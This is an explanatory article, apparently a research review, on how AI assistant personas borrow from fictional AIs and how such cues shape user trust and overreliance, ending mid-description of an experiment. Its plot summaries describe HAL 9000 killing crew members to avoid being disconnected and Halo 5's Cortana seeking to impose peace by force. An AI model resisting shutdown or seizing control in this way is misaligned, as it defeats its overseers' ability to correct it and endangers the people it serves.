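# Assistant personas modelled on fictional AIs and their effect on user reliance

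## Personas, fictional models and overreliance explained

An AI assistant's persona is the character that its maker presents to users through a name, a voice, a manner of speaking, an appearance and advertising. Many personas draw on the talking computers of films, television and games, sometimes openly (Microsoft named its assistant Cortana after a video game character) and sometimes only by hint. The borrowing may only make a product easy to remember, but it may also shape what users expect before they use it, including how able the assistant is, whose side it takes and how much they can leave to it. If those expectations are wrong, some users will accept answers they should have checked, and others will ignore help they could have used.

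A persona cue is a single feature that conveys the persona, such as the name, the voice or a launch slogan. A fictional archetype is a type of AI character that recurs across stories, like the loyal butler, the intimate companion or the ship's computer that turns on its crew.

### The characters

HAL 9000 runs the spacecraft Discovery One in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and speaks throughout in a soft, calm voice. When two astronauts plan to disconnect HAL over an apparent mistake, it kills one of them and the crew members in hibernation. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL acts this way because its orders to hide the purpose of the mission conflicted with its general task of reporting accurately.

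The Star Trek computer also runs a ship, but it has hardly any personality. It answers questions and carries out spoken commands, and the crew mostly treat it as equipment. The actress Majel Barrett voiced it for many years. *Tea, Earl Grey, hot!*, from the University of Toronto, describes how researchers there compared the computer with Alexa and Siri by studying several thousand lines of dialogue from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*.

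KITT is the talking car in the television series *Knight Rider*, which began in 1982. It has a dry sense of humour and an easily bruised ego, and it helps its driver, Michael Knight, fight crime. KITT can take control if Michael wilfully endangers his own life, though a hidden switch under the dashboard can shut off its AI.

JARVIS, from *Iron Man* (2008) and its sequels, manages the inventor Tony Stark's buildings and armoured suits. Its namesake in the comics is a human butler, and the film version keeps the butler's manner and speaks in Paul Bettany's polite English voice.

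Samantha is the operating system in *Her* (2013), voiced by Scarlett Johansson. A lonely man named Theodore falls in love with her, then learns that she is talking to thousands of other people at the same time and is in love with hundreds of them. At the end, all the operating systems leave.

In the *Halo* games, Cortana travels inside the armour of a soldier, the Master Chief, where she advises him, jokes with him and gives him access to enemy systems. In *Halo 5* (2015), she returns as an opponent who wants to impose peace on the galaxy by force. The same name can therefore suggest a faithful partner or a tyrant, depending on which game the user remembers.

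### From a film to a skipped check

The usual argument for caring about any of this is causal, and it has several steps:

fiction → persona cue → expectation → trust → reliance → harm or benefit

A user who has seen *Iron Man* might buy an assistant whose butler's voice reminds them of JARVIS. They expect the assistant to be brilliant and devoted, so they trust it to book a trip and don't read the details. This could save them an afternoon, but they could also end up with a flight from the wrong airport.

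This sequence of effects is easy to describe but hard to demonstrate. The user may never have seen the film, or may take the voice as a joke. High expectations may collapse at the first silly answer. Someone who trusts the assistant may still check its work because the stakes are high, and someone who checks nothing may rarely be misled because the assistant is nearly always right. Even if each of the five links held for a generous 80% of the users who reached it, only about a third of users would complete the sequence (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

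Each arrow therefore needs its own kind of evidence. The evidence for the arrow from fiction to persona cue is mostly what companies have said and done. In Google's *Design Is [Helpful]*, Nandini Stocker contrasted the speech technology people could actually use with the promise of the Star Trek computer, J.A.R.V.I.S. and Samantha. This is good evidence that designers of speech interfaces have these characters in mind, but it doesn't show what users do. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, assert that decades of science fiction reinforce the habit of seeing AI as human-like. The claim is plausible, but they offer it as background in a literature review and do not test it.

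Most experiments start in the middle of the causal chain, with the persona cue. Researchers make a chatbot warmer or more human-like, or change the short description that introduces it, and then measure trust or behaviour. Hardly any experiments use a named fictional character. Experiments that start with the cue can support the links that follow it, but they don't show whether fiction contributed to the cue's effect.

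### Why people respond socially to machines

This matters mainly if people treat assistants as social actors rather than as appliances. The classic argument that they do comes from Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford University, whose research programme is called "computers are social actors" (CASA). *Social and Natural Interfaces* (Nass and Reeves, 1997) sums up the work by claiming that all people expect computers to obey a wide range of social rules, including politeness.

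Reeves and Nass explained this in evolutionary terms. For nearly all of human history, anything that talked back or gave praise was a person, so the brain reacts to such signals quickly and without reflection, and has had no time to learn an exception for machines. This differs from anthropomorphism, which is attributing human qualities such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Reeves and Nass thought anthropomorphism was a conscious belief that takes effort to sustain, while the social response takes no such effort because people automatically accept what seems real as real. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a more recent account of how people respond to chatbots, points out that the effects appeared even in users who explicitly denied that computers deserve social treatment.

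The experiment that made the case, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to a computer. A teacher who asks "how did I do?" tends to get a kinder answer than a stranger who asks about the teacher, and the researchers looked for the same kindness towards a machine:

1. Each student worked with a desktop computer that presented 20 facts about American culture as a tutoring session.
2. The computer gave a 12-question test, told the student that 8 answers were correct, and praised its own teaching.
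3. The student rated the computer on a list of adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly". Some filled in this questionnaire on the same computer, and others on an identical one in another room.

With ten students in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. The ratings on the same computer also varied less between students, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. The finding was striking because the machine had so little persona. It called itself "this computer", never "I", and had no face, voice or name.

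Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment using the original scripts, with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The average rating was 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one. The 1994 difference was so large that it should have been easy to detect with a sample of this size. Heyselaar lists some caveats: the computers were newer models, people used to cloud services may have assumed that the two machines shared data and so been polite to both, and politeness is only one of the social habits that the Stanford group studied.

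Still, the replication is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the theory, in which Reeves and Nass claimed that everyone responds socially to media automatically, whatever their age or knowledge. Heyselaar attributes the difference to novelty, since a computer that commented on its user's performance was unfamiliar in the early 1990s and no longer is. The experiment did not vary novelty, so this remains a hypothesis, as does Heyselaar's suggestion that today's chatbots will lose their social effect in the same way.

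Less of this carries over to an assistant with a persona than the title of Heyselaar's paper might suggest, because both experiments deliberately removed the features that a persona adds. A null result for a nameless desktop computer does not show what happens when an assistant has a name, says "I", and makes jokes in the voice of a butler.

Studies of machines with more social features have had mixed results. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records one attempt to reproduce the politeness effect, a 2020 robot study by Leichtmann and Nitsch, which failed. In January 2026, *One size fits all?* reported that people did not show robots the same small considerations they show other humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. By contrast, *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* describes a close replication of a 2019 experiment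 in which a chatbot wrote in a more human, conversational style. The style still increased users' sense of social presence (roughly, the feeling that somebody is there), although the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

The original CASA experiments also used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, as *The User-In-Context Framework* notes, whereas current assistants remember and adapt. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) asks which configurations of a computer make it a social actor again, which may be a better question than whether computers are social actors. For designers, this means that no cue has a guaranteed effect.

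Language is probably the most important part of the configuration. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA did little more than turn users' sentences back into questions, yet people credited it with understanding. Freire and colleagues describe this "ELIZA effect" as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. They argue that fluent language models strengthen the effect, because coherent and responsive language ordinarily comes from people.

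Fiction could also play a larger part. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) discusses the proposal that people who spend a lot of time with machines gradually develop separate habits for dealing with them, instead of relying on the ones they use with humans. If so, newcomers might take their first such habits from fiction, since many people first encountered a talking computer in a film. This is conjecture, but an experiment could compare users who know the character with users who don't.

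### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Psychologists find that people judge one another mainly on warmth (how well-meaning someone seems) and competence (how able they seem). People judge assistants in much the same way, and the characters above show that the two qualities don't always go together. The Star Trek computer is competent but not especially warm, while Samantha is both. HAL sounds considerate until it locks an astronaut out of the ship.

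Trust can be divided in a similar way. Edwards and Sanoubari (2019), in *A Need for Trust in Conversational Interface Research*, observe that a person may distrust a robot because it seems faulty or because it seems deceitful, and that these are different problems. A questionnaire with only the question "do you trust this assistant?" doesn't separate trust in the assistant's ability from trust in its intentions, and a persona could easily raise one without changing the other.

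Trust is the user's belief that the assistant will serve them well. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer, skipping a check or handing over a task. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to watch what people do to measure reliance. Although the two often occur together, evidence about trust is weak evidence about reliance. An office worker with a deadline may rely on an assistant without trusting it much, and a careful person may trust one and still check its answers.

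Whether reliance is a good thing depends on whether the assistant is right. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, built an experiment around this. Their 199 participants each answered six difficult multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer on the screen, and the researchers arranged for three of the six chatbot answers to be wrong. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong one that the chatbot sometimes gave was Asian elephants. Four outcomes are possible:

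| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot is right** ("dolphins") | Sound reliance | Underreliance |
| **Chatbot is wrong** ("elephants") | Overreliance | Sound rejection |

Participants made both kinds of error, even though they could search the web. Some never saw a reason to question the chatbot, while others checked everything because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for it. (Yazan and colleagues count this as underreliance, although someone who checks a right answer and then accepts it loses only time.) About half the participants used a warm chatbot, full of emojis and enthusiasm, and they agreed with wrong answers more than those who used a neutral one. This supports a path from persona cue to overreliance, but the experiment involved no fictional character, so it didn't test the earlier part of the chain, from fictional character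 to persona cue.

Automation bias is a broader tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It takes two forms. A user may act on something the aid got wrong, which is overreliance as in the table. A user may also miss something because the aid failed to flag it. For example, an assistant may leave an urgent message out of its summary of the morning's email, and the user never opens the inbox. The table has no cell for this second form because there was no answer to accept or reject, and a test that only counts accepted answers will not detect it.

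Calibration is the match between how much users trust or rely on an assistant and how reliable it is. An overall match can mislead. If an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right and a user accepts 80 at random, the proportions match, but on average the user accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. This user would do better to accept everything. Useful calibration means accepting more answers where the assistant is more reliable and fewer where it is less reliable.

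If a more appealing persona leads this assistant's user to accept 90 of the 100 answers, still blindly, the user gains on average 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. If the assistant were right only half the time, the same persona would add 5 of each. Either result is probably fine for film recommendations, but for doses of medicine, the harm from 2 extra wrong answers could outweigh the benefit of the 8 right ones.

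## Identifying what an assistant has borrowed from fiction

Checking the first step in the causal chain, from fiction to persona cue, mostly means reading blog posts, interviews, shareholder letters and, in one case, casting records. This is difficult because people use "inspired by" for very different things. Microsoft gave its assistant a game character's name. Amazon copied what a fictional computer could do, then added a new name and a personality. OpenAI denies imitating anyone for a ChatGPT voice that many listeners associated with Samantha.

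### How to list and grade the cues

A designer or reviewer can work through five steps:

1. Collect what users could meet before or during their first session: the name, the voice, the manner of speaking, the appearance, the launch messages and executives' public remarks. Keep press comparisons on a separate list, because the company didn't write them.
2. Trace each item to the person who said or decided it, and note the date. A headline about a company "building JARVIS" may be a journalist's gloss.
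3. Write down what the cue takes from the character. It could be the name, the job the character does, the way it talks or its relationship with its user.
4. Grade each cue separately, using the table below.
5. Show the product to people who know nothing about the project and ask whether it reminds them of anyone. Don't offer a name, since "does it sound like Samantha?" plants the answer.

| Grade | What the maker has done | Example with JARVIS |
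|---|---|---|
| Adopted name | Given the product the character's own name | The assistant's name is JARVIS |
| Stated inspiration | Said on the record that the character was a model | "We wanted to build JARVIS" |
| Allusion | Hinted at the character without claiming a link | An advertisement in which the assistant tells an inventor that his suit is ready |
| Public resemblance | Nothing that anyone has documented | Reviewers think the voice sounds like Paul Bettany |

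One product's cues often get different grades, so a single verdict on the whole assistant hides most of what a reviewer needs to know.

The grade also measures only how firmly the evidence ties the maker to the character, not how much the character influences users. Google's voice assistant had the codename Majel, according to Fortune (2019), and Majel Barrett was the voice of the Star Trek computer. This is about as direct as borrowing gets within a company, but users who never heard the codename couldn't have formed any expectation from it. Conversely, a resemblance that nobody planned may be obvious to every user. The fifth step is therefore separate from the fourth.

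### Cortana

Cortana, the assistant on Microsoft's Windows Phone 8.1, gets the top grade for its name. Microsoft's *Cortana* (2015), a company blog post, traces the assistant to the *Halo* character. In the United States, Jen Taylor voiced both. The assistant's manner was copied more loosely. Susan Hendrich, a program manager, said that the team had "dialed up" a couple of the character's traits, and described the phone version as wittier and more confident than the one in the games.

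The developers also wanted to borrow Cortana's relationship with her soldier, the Master Chief. Digital Trends quotes Paruchuri, a former product manager, as saying that the team found Cortana a perfect metaphor because she always looked out for him and saw trouble coming. Everyone on the team wanted an assistant like that.

Cortana began as an internal codename, and Microsoft's marketing department preferred "Alyx" because it wanted to reach more people than video game fans. Then somebody found the word "Cortana" in a test version. In *Microsoft Cortana Almost Debuted as Bingo or Alyx*, Paruchuri recalls that more than a million people signed a petition to keep the name. That figure rests on one person's memory, but Windows Central's *Here's what Microsoft's Cortana was almost called before you changed everything* also credits users with persuading Microsoft to keep the fictional character's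 name, and adds that one studio had at first objected to it.

Much of what users later heard from Cortana had little to do with *Halo*, which a reviewer who looked only at the name would miss. In Microsoft Design's *What did we get ourselves into?*, the head of Cortana's writing team describes the early decisions to give the assistant a personality and a female first voice, to make productivity its purpose, and to have it make "chitchat". Users asked what Cortana thought about cheese and whether there was a god. The writers answered by inventing feelings, opinions and hopes for the character, and what they had to invent next depended on what users asked.

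### Alexa and the Star Trek computer

Alexa's stated inspiration is unusually well documented, because Amazon's leaders have repeated the same account for years. In the shareholder letter that opens Amazon's *2018 Annual Report*, Jeff Bezos names the Star Trek computer as the inspiration for Alexa and the Echo speaker that runs it, and lists machine learning and cloud computing as their other origins. David Limp, then in charge of Amazon's devices, had already said in Fortune's *The Exec Behind Amazon’s Alexa* (2016) that the goal was a voice-controlled computer in the cloud that could do "exactly what the Star Trek computer did", which he expected to take "years and years". WBUR (2021) broadcast a recording in which Bezos describes the long-term aim as a computer that people could ask anything and ask to do things for them.

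All three statements describe a job rather than a character, and the Star Trek computer had little character to copy. Amazon had to supply the name and personality itself. Limp explained that the hard consonant in "Alexa" helps the device recognise when someone is addressing it, and that the name recalls the ancient library of Alexandria as a store of all knowledge. He also joked that Alexa might be the world's largest repository of corny jokes. In his letter, Bezos compares the Echo's appearance to that of a Pringles can.

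Someone who graded Alexa by its name, manner and looks would find no trace of *Star Trek*. Executives made the link public in remarks such as a letter to shareholders, which probably few buyers of the speaker had read.

### Zuckerberg's Jarvis

Mark Zuckerberg documented his home assistant in more detail than most companies document their products, though it was never for sale. His announcement, reprinted in January in the World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg’s 2016 resolution* (2016), described a simple AI to run the house and help with work, "kind of like Jarvis in Iron Man". In October he asked on Facebook who should provide the voice. *Iron Man Could Be the Voice of Mark Zuckerberg’s New AI* (Addady, 2016) reported that Robert Downey Jr., who plays Jarvis's master, Tony Stark, had volunteered, with conditions.

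By December, after about 100 hours of programming, Jarvis controlled the lights, temperature, music and security. It also recognised expected visitors by their faces and opened the door for them. In *Mark Zuckerberg Introduces His Smart Butler, Jarvis, to the World*, Zuckerberg (2016) mentions adding a "classic" line as a joke, "I'm sorry, Priscilla. I'm afraid I can't do that." HAL says the original to an astronaut while refusing to let him back into the ship. An assistant named after a loyal butler was therefore quoting a computer that kills its crew. The joke is funny in a family that knows the film, but a company that sold it with a door lock would be relying on strangers to know the film too.

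Zuckerberg also noticed that people attribute more emotional depth to a system once they can speak to it, and he wanted to give Jarvis more humour after adding the voice. This is relevant to whether such cues change what users expect, but it is one builder's impression of speech in general, and he did not compare a JARVIS-like voice with any other. Few people who use an assistant named after JARVIS will know its limits as well as Zuckerberg did. He knew that early versions had looked for keywords such as "bedroom" and "lights", and he doubted that another 1,000 hours of work would produce a system able to learn completely new skills by itself.

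### Grok and *The Hitchhiker's Guide*

Grok has two fictional sources that are easy to confuse. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) presents the chatbot as an AI "modeled after the Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy", by Douglas Adams, that can answer almost anything, with some wit and a "rebellious streak". Robert Heinlein coined the word "grok" for understanding something intuitively, as The Conversation explains, and computer specialists have since adopted it. The name is therefore at most an allusion to Heinlein, since many programmers use the word without thinking of him.

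The Guide is an odd model for a source of answers. In Adams's novel it is an electronic travel book that outsells a more respectable encyclopaedia even though much of it is wrong. In its announcement, xAI promises that Grok will answer "spicy" questions that most other AI systems reject, and warns much further down that it can produce false or contradictory information. Readers of the novel might take the comparison as a joke about accuracy, but people who know only the title have no reason to, and they see the promise to answer almost anything before they reach the warning.

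### JARVIS and Samantha in 2026

In July 2026 several outlets reported that OpenAI wanted to build something like JARVIS, following a talk by its president, Greg Brockman, with a demonstration of ChatGPT Live, a voice interface that can listen and speak at the same time. IT之家's *OpenAI将打造“贾维斯”式语音助手，未来有望登陆第三方智能眼镜* (2026), which relays a CNET report, attributes the goal to OpenAI. Jin (2026), in *Создатели ChatGPT готовят ответ Джарвису из «Железного человека»*, attributes it to Brockman personally. Neither directly quotes anyone naming the character, so JARVIS is probably a stated inspiration, but a recording or transcript is still needed to confirm it.

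It is clearer that the comparison was about JARVIS's ability to act on a spoken request, rather than its butler's accent and manners. Brockman pointed out that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can already operate a whole computer, and predicted that clicking and typing would be a passing stage.

Journalists also draw such parallels on their own. In September, *JARVIS, te vagy az?* (2026), in the Hungarian games magazine PCGURU, described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as if JARVIS had started work as an intern. An October column by a contributor to 钛媒体, *大厂卷 Jarvis，Samantha却在恋爱影游里冒了头？*, distinguishes assistants that work for users, like JARVIS, from companions that talk with them, like Samantha. It classes Meta's Muse, Manus's Cue and OpenAI's Dots with JARVIS. Both comparisons are the writers' own, so they count only as public resemblances and are not evidence of what the companies intended.

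Most of the column promotes two romance games on a platform called Yoroll. These games are a more interesting case than the column's big names. After finishing a game, players can keep chatting or make video calls with its heroines, who are now AI companions with the same names, voices and personalities. The link between fiction and persona is beyond dispute because one platform offers both. The columnist argues that players already have a reason to talk to a character whose struggles they have watched, while a stranger needs an introduction. This is a sales argument, but an experimenter could test its claim about the first part of the causal chain by giving the same companion to people who had played the game and people who hadn't.

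Journalists have also asked the assistants directly. TechRadar's *‘Help, don’t dominate’* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok which science-fiction AI they most want to resemble, and got different answers. Such answers are poor evidence of how the assistants were designed, because a language model will produce a plausible reply whether or not its makers had a character in mind. They are still worth collecting, because a reply such as "I'd like to be the Star Trek computer" gives the user a new persona cue that the company may never have approved.

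### The dispute over Sky

Sky, one of five voices that OpenAI gave ChatGPT in 2023, is the best-documented case of a disputed resemblance. The order of events matters, and most of the dates here come from OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | A casting call goes out, and more than 400 actors respond in under a week |
| May to July 2023 | The casting team draws up a list of 14 actors; OpenAI settles on five, who record in San Francisco |
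| 11 September 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asks Scarlett Johansson to become a sixth voice; she declines a week later |
| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI releases the five voices, including Sky |
| 10 May 2024 | Altman asks Johansson's team whether she would reconsider |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI presents a new model, GPT-4o, and Altman posts one word on X: "her" |
| 19 May 2024 | OpenAI pauses Sky and publishes its account of the casting |
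| 20 May 2024 | Johansson issues a statement, and Altman replies |
| 22 May 2024 | OpenAI adds further dates to its account, including Altman's first approach to Johansson |

According to Johansson, Altman told her in September 2023 that her voice would be "comforting to people" who were uneasy with the technology (Grantham-Philips, 2024, *Scarlett Johansson says she’s ‘shocked, angered and in disbelief’*). She refused. When she heard the demonstration the following May, she said the voice was so similar to hers that her closest friends and news outlets couldn't tell the difference. She hired lawyers, who wrote to Altman asking how OpenAI had created the voice, and she said the company then "reluctantly" agreed to take it down.

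OpenAI said that a different professional actress had recorded Sky in her own voice, and it withheld her name to protect her privacy. Altman said the company had cast the actress before contacting Johansson, had never intended the voice to resemble Johansson's, and had paused its use out of respect for Johansson.

Within days, the Washington Post had examined casting documents and recordings and interviewed people involved, in a report the Spokesman-Review reprinted as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*. The casting flier asked for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had warm, engaging and charismatic voices, but did not ask for a Johansson soundalike. OpenAI had hired the actress who voiced Sky months before Altman first approached Johansson, and her natural voice sounded identical to Sky in brief recordings of her voice test. According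 to her agent, the actress said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. Joanne Jang, who led work on the model's behaviour, said Altman was travelling during much of the casting and had little to do with it. Jang thought the two women sounded nothing alike, though both voices were somewhat breathy and husky.

This is strong evidence against the charge that OpenAI went looking for an imitator after Johansson turned it down, but OpenAI supplied the documents, the agent spoke anonymously, and a casting flier can't show why the people listening to auditions preferred one voice to another. The records also don't explain Altman's own conduct. *Developers criticize OpenAI for disabling the AI voice for ChatGPT* (Jones, 2024) reports that Altman named *Her* as a favourite science-fiction film in September 2023, the month of the first approach to Johansson. The second approach came in May 2024,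 three days before Altman posted the film's title.

On the available evidence, the two main cues therefore get different grades, with the voice classed as a public resemblance and the post as an allusion by the company's chief executive. Much of the argument in May 2024 made no progress because one side was talking about the voice and the other about the post.

OpenAI also wanted the voices to affect trust. Its published casting criteria include "an approachable voice that inspires trust", which fits the reason Johansson says Altman gave her. This is evidence of what OpenAI hoped the cue would do, but it doesn't show whether Sky made anyone trust ChatGPT more.

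### Why an unintended resemblance still counts

A user who hears a husky, playful voice from a computer may think of Samantha and expect her warmth. That expectation comes from what the user hears and remembers, so it doesn't depend on who the actress was, when she signed her contract, or whether OpenAI intended the resemblance. OpenAI's intention matters a good deal for judging its honesty, and it may matter to a court.

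Context also seems to matter. As Jones noted, Sky had been available for months before it suddenly drew attention in May 2024. The actress was the same throughout, but the presentation had changed. In the new demonstrations, the assistant spoke with more emotion, complimented an employee and claimed to be blushing. Altman also mentioned the film's title. These changes came on the same day, so nobody can say which did more to remind people of Samantha. A company should repeat the grading exercise whenever it changes an assistant's manner or advertising, even if it keeps the same voice.

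The casting records did not remove the association once people had made it. More than two years later, in August 2026, TechRadar's *'When I heard the released demo, I was shocked'* still referred to OpenAI's "impersonation" of the actress. Journalists aren't a sample of users, and recognising a voice is different from relying on it. But a designer who plans to correct a false association later with a blog post may not change many people's minds.

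Spike Jonze, who wrote and directed *Her*, has objected to the comparison between Samantha, the film's AI, and the chatbots people use now. At a software conference in New York in June 2026, Jonze described the awkwardness of hearing people praise Samantha as an "incredible user interface". The film was about relationships and intimacy, and Jonze had wanted the audience to feel that Samantha had autonomy, which sets her apart from current chatbots. *Spike Jonze, Filmmaker Behind ‘Her,’ Warns of ‘Manipulative’ AI Chatbot Design* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Jonze calling the two "on the surface similar, but to me personally, not similar". Jonze also considers it manipulative for AIs to pretend to be human, and wants children to grow up knowing that even a very convincing and seductive AI is "an incredible system of pattern recognition".

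Jonze is a good source on what the character was meant to be, though he has no special authority on how chatbots work. Samantha has wishes of her own and eventually leaves. A product can copy her voice and attentiveness without the independence that made her affection meaningful in the story. The October column about romance games makes a similar point from the seller's side, saying that an AI that always goes along with the user is good enough as an assistant but disappointing as a companion.

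### Why companies borrow, and what they risk

Comparing an unfamiliar product to a familiar character makes it easier to understand. Bezos acknowledged in his letter that no customer was asking for the Echo, and that anyone offered an always-on black cylinder for the kitchen in 2013 would have said "No, thank you." Saying "It's like the computer in *Star Trek*" explains what the cylinder is for. The comparison can help inside the company too. Limp described how Amazon's teams write a press release for a product as part of inventing it, and a shared memory of a television programme must make that page easier to write. The other attraction is recognition, as people were campaigning for the name Cortana before Microsoft had announced a name for its assistant.

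An assistant modelled on a fictional AI may promise more than the product can do. In *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, Siegler (2026) reviews assistants that were supposed to take over tedious tasks, from Apple's Knowledge Navigator video through Microsoft's Bob, Clippy and Cortana to Copilot. According to Siegler, they could manage a demo or two but failed nearly everywhere else. This is a columnist's opinion, and much of it concerns older technology. PCGURU points out that GPT-6 Astra can browse the web, fill in forms and install software, so comparing an assistant to JARVIS is less far-fetched than when Zuckerberg was automating a toaster. The comparison may also be riskier now, because users take longer to discover the limits of a good assistant than those of a clumsy one, and may not do so until it fails at something important.

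Other people can also have claims on a borrowed character. A studio objected to the name Cortana even though Microsoft owned the *Halo* games. When OpenAI removed the Sky voice, some customers who liked it complained on the company's forum that a remote resemblance was no reason to remove it. The unnamed actress behind Sky, who had only used her natural voice, wrote that the backlash at times felt personal.

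Some risks come from the type of character borrowed. Many of the best-known helpful AIs in fiction are women who serve men. Grantham-Philips recalls that in 2019 UNESCO criticised the "hardwired subservience" of assistants that have female voices by default. Cortana's writers soon had to deal with abuse and misogyny from users, and drew up principles for how the assistant should answer. They don't say how much of the abuse was due to the character and how much any anonymous chat box would have received.

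Finally, the story an assistant borrows from may be unfinished. Microsoft published its blog post about Cortana in February 2015, and later that year *Halo 5* made the character a villain.

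## Listing what the character leads users to expect

To find out where a persona might mislead people, the designer has to write down what the character leads them to expect, in statements specific enough to test against the product. Knowing what the assistant borrowed from the character isn't enough, because users may interpret it differently. One person could take a butler's voice as a sign of discretion and another as a running joke, and neither will necessarily expect anything the product can't do.

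Most of these statements concern competence, loyalty or autonomy. Loyalty means whose side the assistant takes when the user's interests differ from someone else's, such as its maker's. Autonomy means how much it does without asking.

A single scene can suggest all three traits. In *Iron Man*, Tony Stark tests a new suit by flying it as high as he can, and JARVIS warns him that a dangerous amount of ice is forming on it. JARVIS shows competence by noticing the ice, loyalty by wanting Stark to survive, and autonomy by speaking up unprompted while leaving the decision to him. Somebody who remembers the scene might expect a mail assistant to warn them before they send an angry reply to the whole office. It is easy to check whether the assistant does this, but a description like "clever and devoted" is too vague to check.

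### Surveys of people who remember film robots

Most research on whether fiction shapes expectations links the two directly, without examining the persona cue that comes between them. Much of it is also about robots, so it applies to voice and chat assistants only by analogy.

*Great Expectations?* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2019) reports the most detailed survey. Its 433 respondents, mostly young and well-educated Europeans, said which of 16 robot films and series they had seen and which of 25 characters, including HAL, they remembered. On average, they remembered about nine of the characters. Only about one in ten had ever met a social robot (one built to interact with people), so few had first-hand experience to weigh against what they had seen on screen.

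People with more experience of robots, on screen or off, rated robots' skills more highly. Someone one standard deviation above average in experience rated them about a third of a standard deviation higher (standardised coefficient 0.36). People who rated robots' skills more highly also more strongly expected robots to become part of daily life (0.60). Experience had no clear direct link with that expectation, so any effect of fiction on it probably comes from changing what people think robots can do.

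The 0.36 reflects more than fiction, because "experience" in this analysis combines the characters people remembered, the news reports they had watched and their contact with real robots. The characters counted for most. Respondents also answered questions about films before questions about expectations, so film robots were probably on their minds. And a survey taken at one time can't show whether the experiences or the expectations came first. Horstmann and Krämer rule out causal conclusions for this reason, although their abstract says that experiences with media robots "lead to high expectations".

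Despite all the films they had seen, the respondents gave robots an average of only 1.6 on a five-point scale for human-like skills, compared with 3.6 for machine-like ones. A persona modelled on JARVIS might therefore raise expectations of its ability without convincing many people that it cares about them, though the respondents rated robots, not assistants.

People who remembered more of the characters that respondents generally saw as bad, such as HAL and the Terminator, were somewhat more likely to expect robots to turn on humans (0.28). But all the predictors together, including attitudes to technology, explained less than 6% of the differences between people in this expectation, so the films they remember seem to be a small part of what shapes it.

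Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, found the apparent opposite. Among 379 older adults, those who recalled more film robots were less anxious about robots, and those who recalled human-like or sympathetic ones had more positive attitudes. Both findings can be right, since one survey counted villains separately and the other counted every robot a person could name.

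The second survey included nobody who couldn't recall a robot film, a limitation missing from its abstract. According to Penn State, the researchers asked for up to three films with a robot in them, and 160 people remembered one, 129 two and 90 three, which adds up to the whole sample. The survey can therefore only compare people who recalled one, two or three films. People who already like robots may also watch more films about them.

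The researchers suggest that designers might add features that remind older people of robots in the media, but a correlation is weak support for this advice. The advice also aims to reduce anxiety, and a user who is less anxious about an assistant may know no more about what it can do.

### What people say in interviews

Interviews rely on people's own accounts, but they can show how people use a story when they think about technology. Before their survey, Horstmann and Krämer interviewed 13 students about the robots they expected to meet in daily life. Nine mentioned robot films, and seven mentioned the fear that robots would rise up against humans. Yet 12 of the 13 said robots would not have a will or consciousness of their own, so people can evidently repeat a film's plot without expecting it to happen.

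Earlier studies, including Nader and colleagues (2024), mostly looked at whether science fiction shapes attitudes to AI or makes people more afraid of it. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) also asked what science fiction helps people imagine. They interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half in 2024 and 2025. The students described very bad and very good futures with AI, however unlikely, and separately said what they thought would happen.

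Fifty of the 60 people brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had mentioned it themselves. People did not need to have watched the films to be influenced by them. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Jokes and other people's references may be enough, which weakens one objection to the causal chain, that a persona can't draw on a film the user never saw.

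Students gave their bad AI futures plots but described good ones only briefly and vaguely. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of stories about futures that go well. In the good futures that students did describe, machines usually made life easier by cooking, cleaning or running the house. One student pictured an almost idyllic coexistence in which robots "serve and help us". A company that advertises a digital butler may be offering people the one pleasant future they can already picture, although the interviews don't test this. *Her* was among the few films that students mentioned as a positive example, even though the AI leaves its user at the end.

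Most students treated the stories as exaggerations with some truth in them. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The later group also relied less on films and more on their own use of ChatGPT and similar tools. The two groups were different students and much else changed in the three years between them, so the comparison can't show that using AI caused the shift. The shift is consistent with the idea that fiction matters most where people have no experience of their own. Many people now know roughly what a chatbot's answers are like. Probably far fewer have let an assistant send their mail, so films may influence users' expectations of its autonomy more than their expectations of its answers.

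Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that popular stories distract the public from what AI can do now. They may be right, but the study didn't measure the public's expectations.

### Experiments on fiction and fact

Only an experiment can separate the effect of a story from the habits of people who like such stories. Naneva ran two such experiments, reported in *Attitudes toward robots* (2021).

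In the first, everyone watched the same six-minute video of robots helping elderly people with tasks such as grocery shopping. The robots were real and came from a European research project. Beforehand, one group read that the video was part of a short fiction film for a science-fiction festival and that the robots were remote-controlled props. The other group read that it came from a documentary and showed existing technology.

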